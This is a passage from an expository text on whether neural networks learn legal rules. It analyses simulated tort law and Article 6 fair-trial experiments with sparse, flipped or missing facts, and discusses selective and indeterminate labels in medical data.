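| Damage | 112 | 31 | no separate test |
| Causation | 112 | 31 | no separate test |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 15 | 12 |
| Purpose of the statute | 42 | 12 | no separate test |
| Imputability | 16 | 4 | 11 |

Imputability alone decides the outcome in only sixteen cases, because an act is non-imputable only when all three grounds are absent. An average training set would contain four of them. A network that ignored imputability but applied the rest of the rule perfectly would get those four training cases wrong and the other 496 right. It would score 99.1% on the ordinary test, slightly better than the best of the three averages the actual networks achieved.

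The networks with one hidden layer rejected about 5 of the 16 cases, hardly more than the 4 they would have seen in training. Assuming they got those 4 right, they learned almost nothing about the other 12. The networks with three hidden layers did about the same. For unlawfulness, the networks with one hidden layer rejected about 44 of the 56 cases after seeing around 15. On the same assumption, they were right about roughly 70% of the unseen cases, so they generalised much better for unlawfulness than for the other condition.

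The networks with two hidden layers rejected nearly 9 of the 16, so "largely ignored" is too strong for them. Individual networks also differed considerably from the average. On the imputability test, the standard deviation was about 4 points, or roughly 5 of the 16 cases, for every shape of network. Chance may explain part of this variation, since about one training set in seven would contain two or fewer of these cases.

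Other features of the data also made imputability harder to learn. Each ground for imputing the act is present in 57% of the positive cases and 49% of the negative ones, so no ground predicts much by itself. Damage, by comparison, is present in all of the positive cases and 44% of the negative ones. Each of the sixteen cases also differs in only one fact from three positive cases, those with exactly one ground for imputing the act. The training set contained all three, usually more than once, so a network that treats similar cases alike would tend to accept the sixteen cases too.

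The number of cases seen cannot be the only influence on how well the networks learned a condition. For networks with one hidden layer, subtracting the errors on the two condition tests from the total leaves about 5 errors for damage, causation, purpose and all the cases that fail several conditions at once. So these networks wrongly accepted at most about 12% of the cases that fail only on purpose, compared with 22% of those that fail only on unlawfulness, even though they would have seen fewer of the purpose cases. The purpose exception depends on just two facts, which may make it easier to learn.

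Comparing the two training sets isolates the effect of the missing cases fairly well, but not perfectly. Cases in which imputability alone decides the outcome make up just under 0.9% of both sets, so a network that ignores this condition loses the same share of its training score on either. The larger set adds the other twelve cases, but it also repeats every case more often. Repetition adds no new information, but it may give the training program more steps in which to fit rare cases. A training set with the 500 cases repeated ten times would have separated the two effects, but the study did not include one.

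### Three figures that disagree

The published results for imputability are not fully consistent. Steging and colleagues report that the networks with three hidden layers gave a mean output of 0.875 for acts that are not imputable, where the correct output is 0. They interpret this as wrong answers in 87.5% of these cases, or 14 of the 16. A network that got 14 of them wrong and made no other mistake would score 89.1% on the imputability test, but the accuracy table gives 91.45%, which corresponds to 11 wrong answers. Outputs between 0 and 1 cannot explain the difference, because even if the outputs for the other five cases were all just under 0.5, the mean for all sixteen would stay below 0.85.

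The figures for unlawfulness conflict in the opposite direction. The mean output for lawful acts is 0.018, which suggests almost no errors, but an accuracy of 92.96% implies that the networks wrongly accepted about 12 of the 56 lawful acts. Both mean outputs are simple fractions of the number of cases, since 0.875 is 14/16 and 0.018 is 1/56 rounded. So they may describe one network rather than the average of fifty, although the paper presents them as averages.

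Steging's slides give a third figure, a Matthews correlation coefficient of about 26. If the networks accepted every positive case, that score means they wrongly accepted about 15 of the 16. The three figures therefore imply 11, 14 or 15 wrong acceptances. The exact number is uncertain, but all three figures mean that networks of this shape usually imposed a duty on people to whom the act could not be imputed.

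### Why a lookup table would have done better

Steging and colleagues trained on the smaller set because of an objection they raise to their own results with 5,000 cases. Someone who has every possible case and its answer could probably use a lookup table instead of a neural network.

The objection also limits what the perfect scores can show. A network that gets all 1,024 cases right computes the rule in the sense that it always gives the correct answer. But it saw all of these cases in training, including those in the condition tests, so its score cannot show whether it would have worked out any of them from the others. The smallest network, however, probably relies on regularities in the rule, because its 145 adjustable numbers leave little room to store 1,024 answers one by one.

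If the count above is right, a lookup table would have scored higher than the networks even with 500 cases. A table that stored the 362 cases in the training set and returned "no" for everything else would score 100% on every test in the study, including imputability, because all the missing cases are negative. It would do this without representing any of the conditions. A perfect score on these tests is therefore weaker evidence that a network has learned the conditions than it would be if some positive cases had been held back. The networks' errors are still informative, because a network that imposes a duty when there is no ground for imputing the act has not learned the imputability condition.

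The ordinary test was lenient for a related reason. All of its positive cases and about a quarter of its negative ones, nearly two thirds of the test in total, would have appeared in the training set. Assuming the networks made no errors on those cases, they averaged between 95% and 97% on the new negative cases.

### What changes in a larger domain

Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible cases. With twenty facts there are more than a million, and 500 training cases cover about 0.05% of them. Testing a network on every possible case is still easy when a program can compute the answers from a known rule, as it can here. But if people have to decide each case, they could never supply all of them for training.

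Low coverage is not necessarily a serious problem, however. Suppose we added ten irrelevant facts, such as the day of the week, to the ten in tort law. The share of negative cases that depend on imputability alone would stay the same, so a balanced training set of 500 would still contain about four of them. The network might learn false patterns from the irrelevant facts, and the set could no longer include every positive case, so the network might misclassify both positive and negative cases. But the evidence for the imputability condition would not shrink in proportion to coverage. In the welfare benefit domain, too, networks trained on a few thousand well-chosen claims did fairly well on both difficult conditions, although those claims covered a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

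More alternative grounds would make the problem worse. If the law recognised five grounds for imputing an act instead of three, there would be 4,096 possible cases, 3,600 of them negative. Still only sixteen would fail on imputability alone, and a balanced training set of 500 would contain about one of them. Conditions that can be met in many ways are therefore especially easy to miss in randomly generated data, because few combinations of facts violate them.

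Someone who knows the rule can find the missing cases and add them to the training data. For imputability in tort law, only about a dozen are missing. Steging and colleagues tried tailored training data for the welfare benefit but not for tort law, so it is not known how well adding so few cases would work.

Court files would contain a different mix of cases from this experiment. Three quarters of the 1,024 cases lack damage or causation, and few people would sue over those. Among claims that reach court, a larger share might depend on imputability, which would make that condition easier to learn than it was here. But if lawyers advise clients not to sue when nobody can be held answerable, the files would lack such cases for a reason connected with the rule itself, and collecting more files of the same kind would not supply them.

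## Simulated human rights cases with small, inconsistent and incomplete data

The training data in the tort law experiment had only one defect, missing cases. In 2023 Steging and colleagues studied small, inconsistent and incomplete training data in turn, using simulated cases about the right to a fair trial. They also asked whether a tailored training set, the remedy from the welfare benefit experiment, still helps when the tailored data are defective.

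### An expert model of Article 6

The European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to a fair trial in its Article 6. People who believe a state has violated this right can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which examines whether the procedure was fair, not whether the national court reached the right result.

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, turned the article into a tree of yes-or-no findings with a legal expert's help. The bottom level contains basic facts, such as whether the applicant had free access to an interpreter. Logical formulas combine these facts into intermediate findings, such as whether the applicant could examine witnesses, and combine those findings into five issues. The verdict depends on whether all five issues hold.

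Steging and colleagues say their version of this model has 32 basic facts and 14 intermediate findings. The appendix to the published model lists 35 and 12, so the two versions probably differ slightly. Both have the same five issues and the same formulas for issues 1, 2 and 4. The counts below follow the published formulas, with one evident misprint corrected.

| Issue | What must hold | Basic facts | Combinations that satisfy it |
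|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant is a victim | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | The application is admissible | 3 | 1 of 8 |
| 3 | The proceedings were fair and public | 16 | 144 of 65,536 |
| 4 | The national court presumed the applicant innocent | 3 | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | The applicant had the minimum rights of defence | 12 | 2 of 4,096 |

Issues 1, 2 and 4 hold only if all of their facts are true. Issue 5 similarly requires eleven facts to each have the right value. A twelfth fact, whether the applicant waived the right to defend himself, drops out of the published formula.

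Issue 3 is harder because it includes a rule about publicity. Four facts state that there was no reason, such as privacy or public safety, to exclude the public. If all four are true, both the hearing and the judgment must be public. If any is false, neither may be public. Whether a public hearing counts for or against the case therefore depends on other facts, just as the effect of distance depended on the type of patient in the welfare benefit.

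Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 288 combinations that satisfy all five issues, out of about 34 billion (2³⁵). No training set could cover the negative cases, but 2,500 positive cases, drawn evenly, would include practically all 288 positive combinations several times each. Only the negative cases in an ordinary test would then be new to the network, as probably happened in tort law.

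Steging and colleagues label a case "violation" when all five issues hold, which apparently reverses the legal meaning. In the program by Collenette and colleagues, a case that satisfies every issue ends in a finding of no violation. *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2020) describes an earlier version, in which a violation requires a victim, an admissible application and at least one failure on issues 3 to 5. The reversal does not change what a network has to learn from the labels, but the cases labelled "violation" are the ones in which the applicant received a fair trial.

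### A method in four steps

In 2021 Steging and colleagues had proposed a three-step procedure for evaluating a network's rationale and suggested that the results could guide changes to the training data. The 2023 version makes retraining the fourth step:

1. Measure the network's performance on an ordinary test set, and continue if it is high enough.
2. Use knowledge of the rule to build a condition test set for each condition of interest.
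3. Score the network on these sets.
4. If it has learned some conditions badly, train it again on a tailored training set.

In these experiments, Steging and colleagues ignored the threshold in step 1 because they wanted to know whether poor networks could improve too. They trained three-layer perceptrons on 5,000 cases, half of them positive. The facts in the negative cases were random, except that at least one issue had to fail. For each issue, they built a condition test set of 5,000 cases with random values for the facts behind that issue. The tailored training set also had 5,000 cases, half of them positive, but each negative case failed exactly one issue. They repeated the whole process 100 times with new data. The table gives the mean MCC.

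| Test set | Original training set | Tailored training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 (victim) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 (admissible) | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 (fair and public) | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 (presumed innocent) | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 (rights of defence) | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The original networks learned the three simple issues almost perfectly but did worse on the two complex ones. Tailoring removed most of that difference. It also raised the SHAP values for the facts behind issues 3 and 5, which is consistent with the improved scores.

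These networks did far better on clean data than those in the welfare benefit experiment, which barely learned two conditions under the original design. Steging and colleagues attribute the differences between issues to complexity, but the number of decisive cases probably matters too. They do not report that number, which depends on how their program made an issue fail. If the program had set each fact to true or false with equal probability, practically every negative case would have failed both issue 3 and issue 5. No training case would have failed on issue 1 alone, and the perfect score on issue 1 would be hard to explain.

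The scores fit better if the program first chose at random which issues would fail. Five issues can fail in 31 combinations, so about 81 of the 2,500 negative cases would fail on any given issue alone. If half the cases in each condition test set are also positive and the networks err only by accepting negative cases, the original networks accepted about 7% of the cases that fail only on issue 3 and 5% of those that fail only on issue 5. At those rates, 81 cases of each kind in the ordinary test would produce about 10 errors, while the ordinary MCC of 99.49 corresponds to about 13. For the tailored networks, the same calculation gives 2 errors, and the ordinary score corresponds to 2 or 3. This agreement makes this reading of the design plausible but doesn't prove it, and the estimates below rely on it.

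It would also explain why tailoring raised the ordinary test score here but lowered it for the welfare benefit. About a sixth of the negative cases in the ordinary test here would fail on a single issue, enough for a network to raise its score by classifying them correctly.

### A trial with one missing right

The condition tests have the same weakness as the ordinary test, but within a single issue. Cases that fail issue 5 through random facts have five or six faults on average. Only about one in 186 has a single fault, for example a defendant who had every right except an interpreter. A network that wrongly accepted every single-fault case, and made no other mistakes, would still have an MCC of about 99.5 on a test of issue 5 in which half the cases are positive, which is higher than the tailored networks' 99.08.

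Their score is therefore compatible with accepting every trial in which the defendant lacked exactly one of these rights. The tailored training data would have done little to prevent that. If its negative cases were split evenly among the issues, 500 of them failed issue 5, and only two or three of those lacked just one right. These estimates use the published formulas, so they are approximate for the version with 32 facts. Tailoring by issue isolates the issue but not the facts behind it, so testing whether a network has learned the right to an interpreter requires cases in which only the interpreter is missing.

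### Training sets from 10 to 40,000 cases

In the first of their three experiments with defective data, Steging and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 10 to 40,000 cases, none of which contained wrong or unknown facts. More data improved both the ordinary scores and the scores on every issue. The tailored networks did better throughout, but their advantage was greatest with small training sets and shrank as both kinds of network approached a perfect score.

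For the welfare benefit, twenty times as much data in the original design still left large gaps in the rationale. More data may have worked better here because a larger share of the cases were decisive. If the reading above is right, a fair trial set of 40,000 cases would contain about 645 that fail only on a given issue, compared with about 29 that fail only on the age condition in the welfare set of 50,000.

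Tailoring increases the number of such cases about sixfold at every dataset size. A tailored set of 1,000 cases would have as many for each issue as an original set of about 6,200. With 40,000 cases, even the original design produces plenty, so the extra ones matter less.

The lower end of the range is the realistic one for data of this form. A court may publish thousands of judgments, but a network of the kind tested here cannot use one until someone has turned it into a list of facts. Collenette and colleagues tested their program on 40 real cases, whose facts people had to work out by hand. *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes two studies in which trained annotators coded judgments according to a model of this type.

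### How flipped facts multiply

To simulate inconsistency, Steging and colleagues flipped facts in both the original and the tailored training sets and left the labels unchanged. They raised the share of flipped facts from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The test cases had no errors.

A few wrong facts can spoil many cases, because a positive case needs many facts to be right at once. Issues 1, 2 and 4 depend on seven facts, all of which must be true. With 10% of the facts flipped, the probability that all seven survive is

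$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

so fewer than half of the positive cases still satisfy even these three issues. The next table extends the calculation to the other two, using the published formulas and assuming that all 288 positive combinations are equally common.

| Facts flipped | Issues 1, 2 and 4 still hold | Issue 3 still holds | Issue 5 still holds | All five still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 61% | 57% | 24% |
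| 10% | 48% | 36% | 31% | 5% |
| 20% | 21% | 12% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0.006% |

At a 10% error rate, about 95% of the positive cases contradict the rule. Almost all negative cases remain consistent with it, because random flips are very unlikely to make a case meet every condition it had failed. Nearly half of the training set therefore contradicts the rule, almost always because the label is "yes" when the rule gives "no" for the recorded facts. The random errors in the facts thus act much like systematic label noise.

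A single wrong fact can also reverse a program's verdict in a real case. The program by Collenette and colleagues gave the wrong verdict in only one of its 40 test cases, *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. The researchers traced the mistake to a fact they had coded wrongly, about unreasonable delays by the government. Similar errors in other cases may have gone unnoticed because they did not change the verdict.

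### Where tailoring stopped helping

Scores on all the tests fell as Steging and colleagues flipped more facts. On the ordinary test, the tailored networks did better than the original ones as long as fewer than 30% of the facts were wrong. On the condition tests, their advantage tended to last until about 40% of the facts were wrong.

Counting one kind of record shows how tailoring can help with wrong facts. A record that meets every condition except that the applicant is not a victim may be a negative case that fails on issue 1, or a positive case in which that fact was flipped. In the original training set of 5,000, with 10% of the facts flipped, about 250 of the 2,500 positive cases have the victim fact wrong. Of the 81 cases that truly fail on issue 1 alone, about 73 still show it. Errors in other facts reduce both groups by the same proportion, so such a record is more than three times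 as likely to be labelled yes as no. A network that fits these data well should therefore accept it, even though applying the rule to the record gives no.

In the tailored set, about 450 of the 500 cases that fail on issue 1 still show the fault, compared with the same 250 flipped positive cases. The more likely label for a record showing the fault is now no, so fitting the data leads the network towards the rule. By this count, the more likely label contradicts the rule once more than about 3% of facts are flipped in the original set, or 17% in the tailored one. A network may not follow these thresholds because it generalises from many kinds of record at once, so the count explains the direction of the effect better than its range.

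More data of the same kind would not move the thresholds, because the numbers of flipped and genuine cases would grow in proportion. Wrong facts are therefore a different problem from a small training set. For the same reason, it matters less that Steging and colleagues give the size of the sets with flipped or unknown facts as 50,000 cases in one place and 5,000 in another. The larger size would reduce chance variation and raise the scores at the error-free end of the range, but the proportions would be the same.

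Tailoring can become a disadvantage at high error rates. With 30% of the facts flipped, a record contains about ten errors on average, which makes a tailored negative case that fails only because the applicant is not a victim very hard to distinguish from a positive case. The original negative cases fail between two and three issues on average, so they still differ more from positive cases.

Steging and colleagues conclude that tailoring gives better results "regardless of the amount of inconsistency", but their results do not support this. They point out that data with more than 30% wrong facts are uncommon in practice, which is a reasonable defence of the method but a narrower claim.

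### Why flipping every fact does not reverse the answers

All the curves dip sharply around 50%, to scores at or below zero, and then rise slowly. At exactly 50%, each recorded fact is effectively random, so the facts carry no information about the label and a network trained on them should score 0 on average.

Above 50%, most facts are the opposite of the truth. One might expect a network trained on completely inverted facts to get every clean test case wrong and score -100, but its score is about 0. The reason is that inverting the facts of a case does not invert its label. Suppose the rule requires *k* facts to be true and all 2ᵏ possible cases are equally common. A network trained on inverted facts learns to say yes only when all *k* facts are false. On clean cases it wrongly rejects the single positive case and wrongly accepts one negative case, but it correctly rejects all the others.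 Its score is

$$\text{MCC} = -\frac{100}{2^k - 1}$$

This is indeed -100 with one fact, but -33 with two and already -0.8 with the seven facts of issues 1, 2 and 4. In the full fair trial domain, such a network classifies practically every case as negative. For the same reason, flipping all facts makes the positive cases inconsistent but leaves nearly all the negative ones correctly labelled, so Steging and colleagues are not quite right that every case becomes inconsistent.

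The scores are negative when just over 50% of facts are flipped, probably because the networks have learned only a loose, inverted correlation. If positive cases tend to have more false facts than negative ones but follow no exact pattern, a network will accept many records with a lot of false facts. Those records are negative cases in clean data, so the network misclassifies them. As the share of flipped facts approaches 100%, the inverted pattern becomes exact, the network accepts fewer clean cases, and the score returns to 0.

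### Unknown facts do less harm than wrong ones

In the last experiment, Steging and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the training facts with 0.5, the code for an unknown fact. Scores again fell as more facts were replaced, and reached 0 at 100%, when all cases looked the same. But the tailored networks still scored higher at every level below 100%.

By the same arithmetic, only 48% of the positive cases have all seven facts for issues 1, 2 and 4 on record when 10% of the facts are unknown. But unlike a flipped fact, an unknown fact does not contradict the label. No positive case records that the applicant is not a victim, however many facts are missing, so each negative case that does record it remains sound evidence for the rule. Even with half of the facts unknown, about 250 of the 500 tailored cases that fail on issue 1 would still show the fault. Tailoring supplies more of this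 evidence at every level of missing facts, which may be why its advantage did not disappear as it did with flipped facts.

Steging and colleagues regard the incomplete cases as still consistent with the expert model because the model has a default value for unknown facts. The cases are consistent only when the default leads to the same verdict as the deleted value. The published program treats any fact the user does not list as false. If the victim fact were deleted from a positive case, the program would therefore give a negative verdict, but the case would keep its positive label in the training set.

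The experiment also deleted facts at random, whereas facts missing from real cases tend to be missing for a reason. When Collenette and colleagues coded *Moser v. Austria*, they found no discussion of whether the applicant had been told of the charge in a language they understood. They assumed that the application would have mentioned a failure to do so, and recorded that the applicant had been told. In files like these, a missing fact is usually one that nobody disputed, so its absence is informative and 0.5 would be a poor code for it. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that in practice only irrelevant facts should be missing, which their simulation did not take into account.

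### Wrong labels instead of wrong facts

Steging and colleagues leave tests with flipped labels, or with flipped groups of related facts, for future research. Their results for randomly flipped facts don't show how flipped labels would affect the network. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, every possible case still has the right label nine times out of ten, and the rule remains the best prediction for each case until half the labels are wrong. Flipped facts can make the wrong answer more likely than the right one at much lower rates. Flipping every label would give a score near -100, because the network would learn the opposite of the rule.

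A network may still fail to find the rule among wrong labels. When most training cases appear only once, it may memorise the errors. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* describes a 2025 experiment that flipped each label in a simulated set of 100 training cases with a probability of 10%. Training then went through two distinct stages. Without the flips, learning of the real signal dominated memorisation throughout.

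Other recent tests suggest considerable robustness to wrong labels, though not on legal rules. Two of them used TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled examples. In simulations with a known best possible classifier, *TabPFN* (2025) found that wrong training labels made its predictions only slightly worse. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), flipping up to 35% of the labels did not reduce its ROC-AUC, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The two informative inputs also kept their high ranking. Both results suggest that TabPFN can find correlations between inputs and labels despite wrong labels, but neither shows that it combines the inputs correctly. A points system can rank cases well and still put the dividing line in the wrong place, and the welfare benefit experiment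 showed that a high ranking of the right inputs is weak evidence that a network has learned the rule. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) covers 2% to 32% wrong labels in modular arithmetic, where the rule is known exactly.

### Simulated defects and real case files

Steging and colleagues studied each defect separately, but a real collection of coded judgments would be small, partly wrong and incomplete at the same time. Together, these defects could do more harm than any of them does separately. In an original training set of 500 cases, only about eight would fail on any given issue alone. If 10% of the facts were flipped, it would be a matter of chance whether enough of those eight cases remained intact for the network to learn anything from them.

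Errors in the facts of real cases are also unlikely to be random. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) trained language models to assign the elements of an Article 6 model to real cases. The language models did best on the most common elements. If a network were trained on facts coded this way, the errors would be concentrated in the rare facts, for which the training data already contain the fewest decisive cases.

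The clean test cases are the right choice for testing whether a network has learned the rule, but they do not show how it would perform in use, where new files would also contain errors. If one fact in ten is normally wrong, a file that shows a single fault often belongs to a case with none. Accepting the file may then be the better guess, although that would be hard to justify to a defendant who really had no interpreter.

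In the original design, negative cases fail several issues at once, but real cases before the Court do not seem to. Collenette and colleagues note that typically one particular point is in dispute. In the main findings they list for the five violations in their 2020 test, every failure belongs to issue 3, such as delay or lack of access to a court. They chose these cases to exercise different parts of the program, so the five are weak evidence of how often each issue fails. If judgments generally depend on one issue, they resemble the tailored set in that respect, but they may include hundreds of examples for one issue and almost none for another. The mix also depends on which files the developer collects, since the Court rejects about 90% of all applications as inadmissible, and those would fail on issue 2.

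Tailoring data by simulation requires someone who knows the rule, and Steging and colleagues concede that a program containing that rule would do better than a network. The method is more useful where people know only part of the rule. Lawyers who can tell which issue decided a judgment could select cases that fail on a single issue, even without a formula for any of the issues. Nobody has tested such a selection in this domain, and real judgments come with no complete rule to check the result against. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (2026), lawyers instead judged the passages software had picked out as the reasons for a classifier's decisions on Articles 6 and 8. As the title indicates, they often found the reasons in other passages.

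## Court judgments and hospital records in which true outcomes are missing

In every simulated case so far, a program computed the label from a known rule. Real files record what happened after people made decisions, and some of those decisions keep anyone from observing the outcome a developer wants to predict. For example, nobody finds out how a court would have ruled if the parties settle, or whether a defendant would have come back for trial if the judge refuses bail.

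Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision selects which cases get a label. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) defines a broader problem, label indeterminacy, in which at least some true labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in requires an arbitrary choice or an unverifiable assumption. The definition also covers cases where experts disagree and there is no principled way to combine their opinions. Indeterminate labels differ from ordinary label noise, where a correct label exists and someone could in principle look it up.

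### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

The best-known example comes from the mid-1990s, when a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program, which learned written rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate to below the average. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk.

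The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. (ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

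Caruana and colleagues inferred, but nobody showed, that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern. They reasoned that the other program had learned it, so networks accurate enough to beat that program's rules must have learned it too. They write that the networks "certainly" did, while Caruana (2017) writes "probably" in the slides for a talk. The case is therefore good evidence that the data contained a misleading pattern, but weaker evidence of what a neural network learned from it.

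Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so doctors can inspect every part of it. It again gave asthma patients a lower risk, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

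### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients and wants to know who can safely do without intensive care. The last column of the table shows the numbers it needs, which are the outcomes without intensive care. For asthma patients those outcomes are hypothetical, because none of them went without it.

| Patients | Number | Care they received | Recorded deaths | Deaths without intensive care |
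|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | intensive | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) |
| Without asthma | 9,000 | ordinary | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) |

A network trained on the recorded deaths would learn that asthma cuts the risk of death by more than half, when asthma actually more than doubles it. An ordinary test would not reveal the error, because the test patients would come from the same records, in which asthma patients had intensive care. If the hospital relied on the network's predictions and moved asthma patients to ordinary wards, 200 more of them would die.

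More records of the same kind would not help. With ten times as many, about 500 of 10,000 asthma patients would have died, still 5%. The standard error would shrink from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.2, so the hospital would have a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Random label noise tends to average out in a large dataset, but the effect of intensive care does not, because it changes asthma patients' outcomes in one direction.

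A condition test set for asthma would expose the problem, but the hospital would have to withhold intensive care from asthma patients to build one. Caruana noted in his 2017 slides that collecting the correct data would be unethical.

Whether the recorded deaths are the wrong labels depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive. For that purpose 5% is correct, and the pattern misleads only someone who plans to change the care.

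### What each repair assumes

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a model with the asthma problem. The next table shows them applied to the invented hospital, where the right answer is 25%.

| Repair | Predicted risk for an asthma patient | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Intensive care saves nobody |
| Train without asthma patients | about 11% | Asthma does not affect the risk |
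| Delete the asthma input | 10.4% | Asthma does not affect the risk, and no other input reveals it |
| Label every asthma patient as a death | 100% | All of them would have died |
| Set the effect of asthma by hand | whatever the expert chooses | The expert knows the true risk |

Even if the asthma input is deleted, a network could recover part of the asthma pattern from the remaining facts, because the real records also listed wheezing. Of these repairs, only setting the effect by hand can give the right answer here, and it requires someone who already knows roughly what the network was supposed to learn.

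Another statistical method, inverse propensity weighting, gives extra weight to the rare cases whose outcome is visible. Suppose the doctors had treated 20 of the 1,000 asthma patients on an ordinary ward. Each of the 20 would count 50 times, to stand in for the whole group. If the doctors had picked them at random, about five would die, and the weighted estimate would be about 250 deaths, which is correct.

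The method makes two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call positivity, is that every kind of patient had some chance of ordinary care. Weighting can't make up for a group with no visible outcomes. The second is that the records contain every fact that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's chances of survival. If the doctors had picked the 20 mildest cases and only one died, the weighted estimate would be 50 deaths, or 5%, the same figure the method was supposed to correct. If the records don't say how ill each patient was, nobody could tell that the doctors had chosen this way. The estimate is also unstable, since a single death adds 50 to the total.

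### Ten ways to label the same patients

Schoeffer and colleagues tested how much the choice of method for handling missing outcomes matters, using data on patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors see no prospect of recovery, families often agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have woken up. Of 2,676 patients from one American hospital, 1,650 died this way. The outcomes of the other 1,026 are known.

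A panel of 38 specialists had reviewed many of these deaths and estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Schoeffer and colleagues used 1,428 cases that each had three such estimates. They built ten versions of the training data, four using only hospital records and six also using the panel's estimates. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on each version.

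The ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but disagreed widely on patients whose life support had been withdrawn. Doctors often treat a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing life support, so the researchers counted how many of these patients each model estimated to have a 1% chance or less.

| How the model handles withdrawn life support | Patients at or below 1% |
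|---|---|
| Assume that none of these patients would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Leave these patients out of training | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and weight the remaining patients | 31.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | 23.4% |
| Use the most optimistic of three specialists | 0.6% |

The assumption in the first row is very common in biomedical research. A model trained under this assumption partly learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. If a hospital followed the model, more patients would die, and their deaths would seem to confirm its predictions.

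For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. The models also ranked the patients differently, so they did not differ only in general optimism. The model trained on the most optimistic specialist gave one patient a chance of over 70%, while the one that copied similar patients gave under 5%. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

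This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, but their predictors all learn from the same labels, and a better test can show which of them fail. Here the labels differ, and the true outcomes needed to check them are missing.

Schoeffer and colleagues argue that new information cannot settle a past case, because the outcome in question never happened. For future patients, a trial that continued treatment for randomly chosen patients would show how often people like them recover. But such a trial is unlikely, because doctors would have to keep treating people they consider beyond help, often against the family's wishes.

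### When agreement with experts makes predictions worse

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the drawbacks of using expert estimates to fill in missing outcomes. Their data, also from one hospital, covered 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without, each assessed by at least three experts. They trained neural networks to predict the known outcomes and to match the experts' average estimate for the other patients, and they varied how much weight the estimates received. They could also give known bad outcomes more weight than good ones.

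The table compares three of these networks. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of recovery and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery), so lower is better. The last row, which is not in the paper, is for a program that gives every patient a 68% chance of recovery, the share of patients with known outcomes who recovered.

| Network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
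|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Always 68% | 0.500 | 0.218 | – |

The AUC is almost the same for all three networks because it depends only on how a network ranks patients, and a network can lower every patient's predicted probability without changing the ranking. The probabilities themselves changed drastically. On known outcomes, the network that matched the experts most closely was much less accurate than a program that ignores the patient, and even the network that used the experts moderately was slightly less accurate than that program.

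Part of this loss comes from the extra weight on bad outcomes, which counted 8 times as much as good ones in the moderate network and 32 times as much in the strong one. Another type of model, which used the experts' average as a training label, had a Brier score of 0.173 and an average gap of 0.164. So the loss from agreeing with experts need not be as large as the table suggests, but every model that moved closer to them had some loss.

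A likely reason is that the inputs do not separate the two groups. The networks received a short list of early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and a movement score, while the experts worked from a fuller summary of each case. If two patients look alike on the short list, but one recovered and the experts gave the other almost no chance of recovery, a network has to give both an intermediate prediction.

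The network trained only on known outcomes predicted a good chance of recovery for many of the patients whose outcomes were unknown, while the experts were far more pessimistic. The experts' estimates are probably closer to the truth because they had more information. But their experience also comes from hospitals that withdraw life support, so they may rarely have seen what happens when treatment continues for patients they consider hopeless.

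### Judgments that no higher court reviewed

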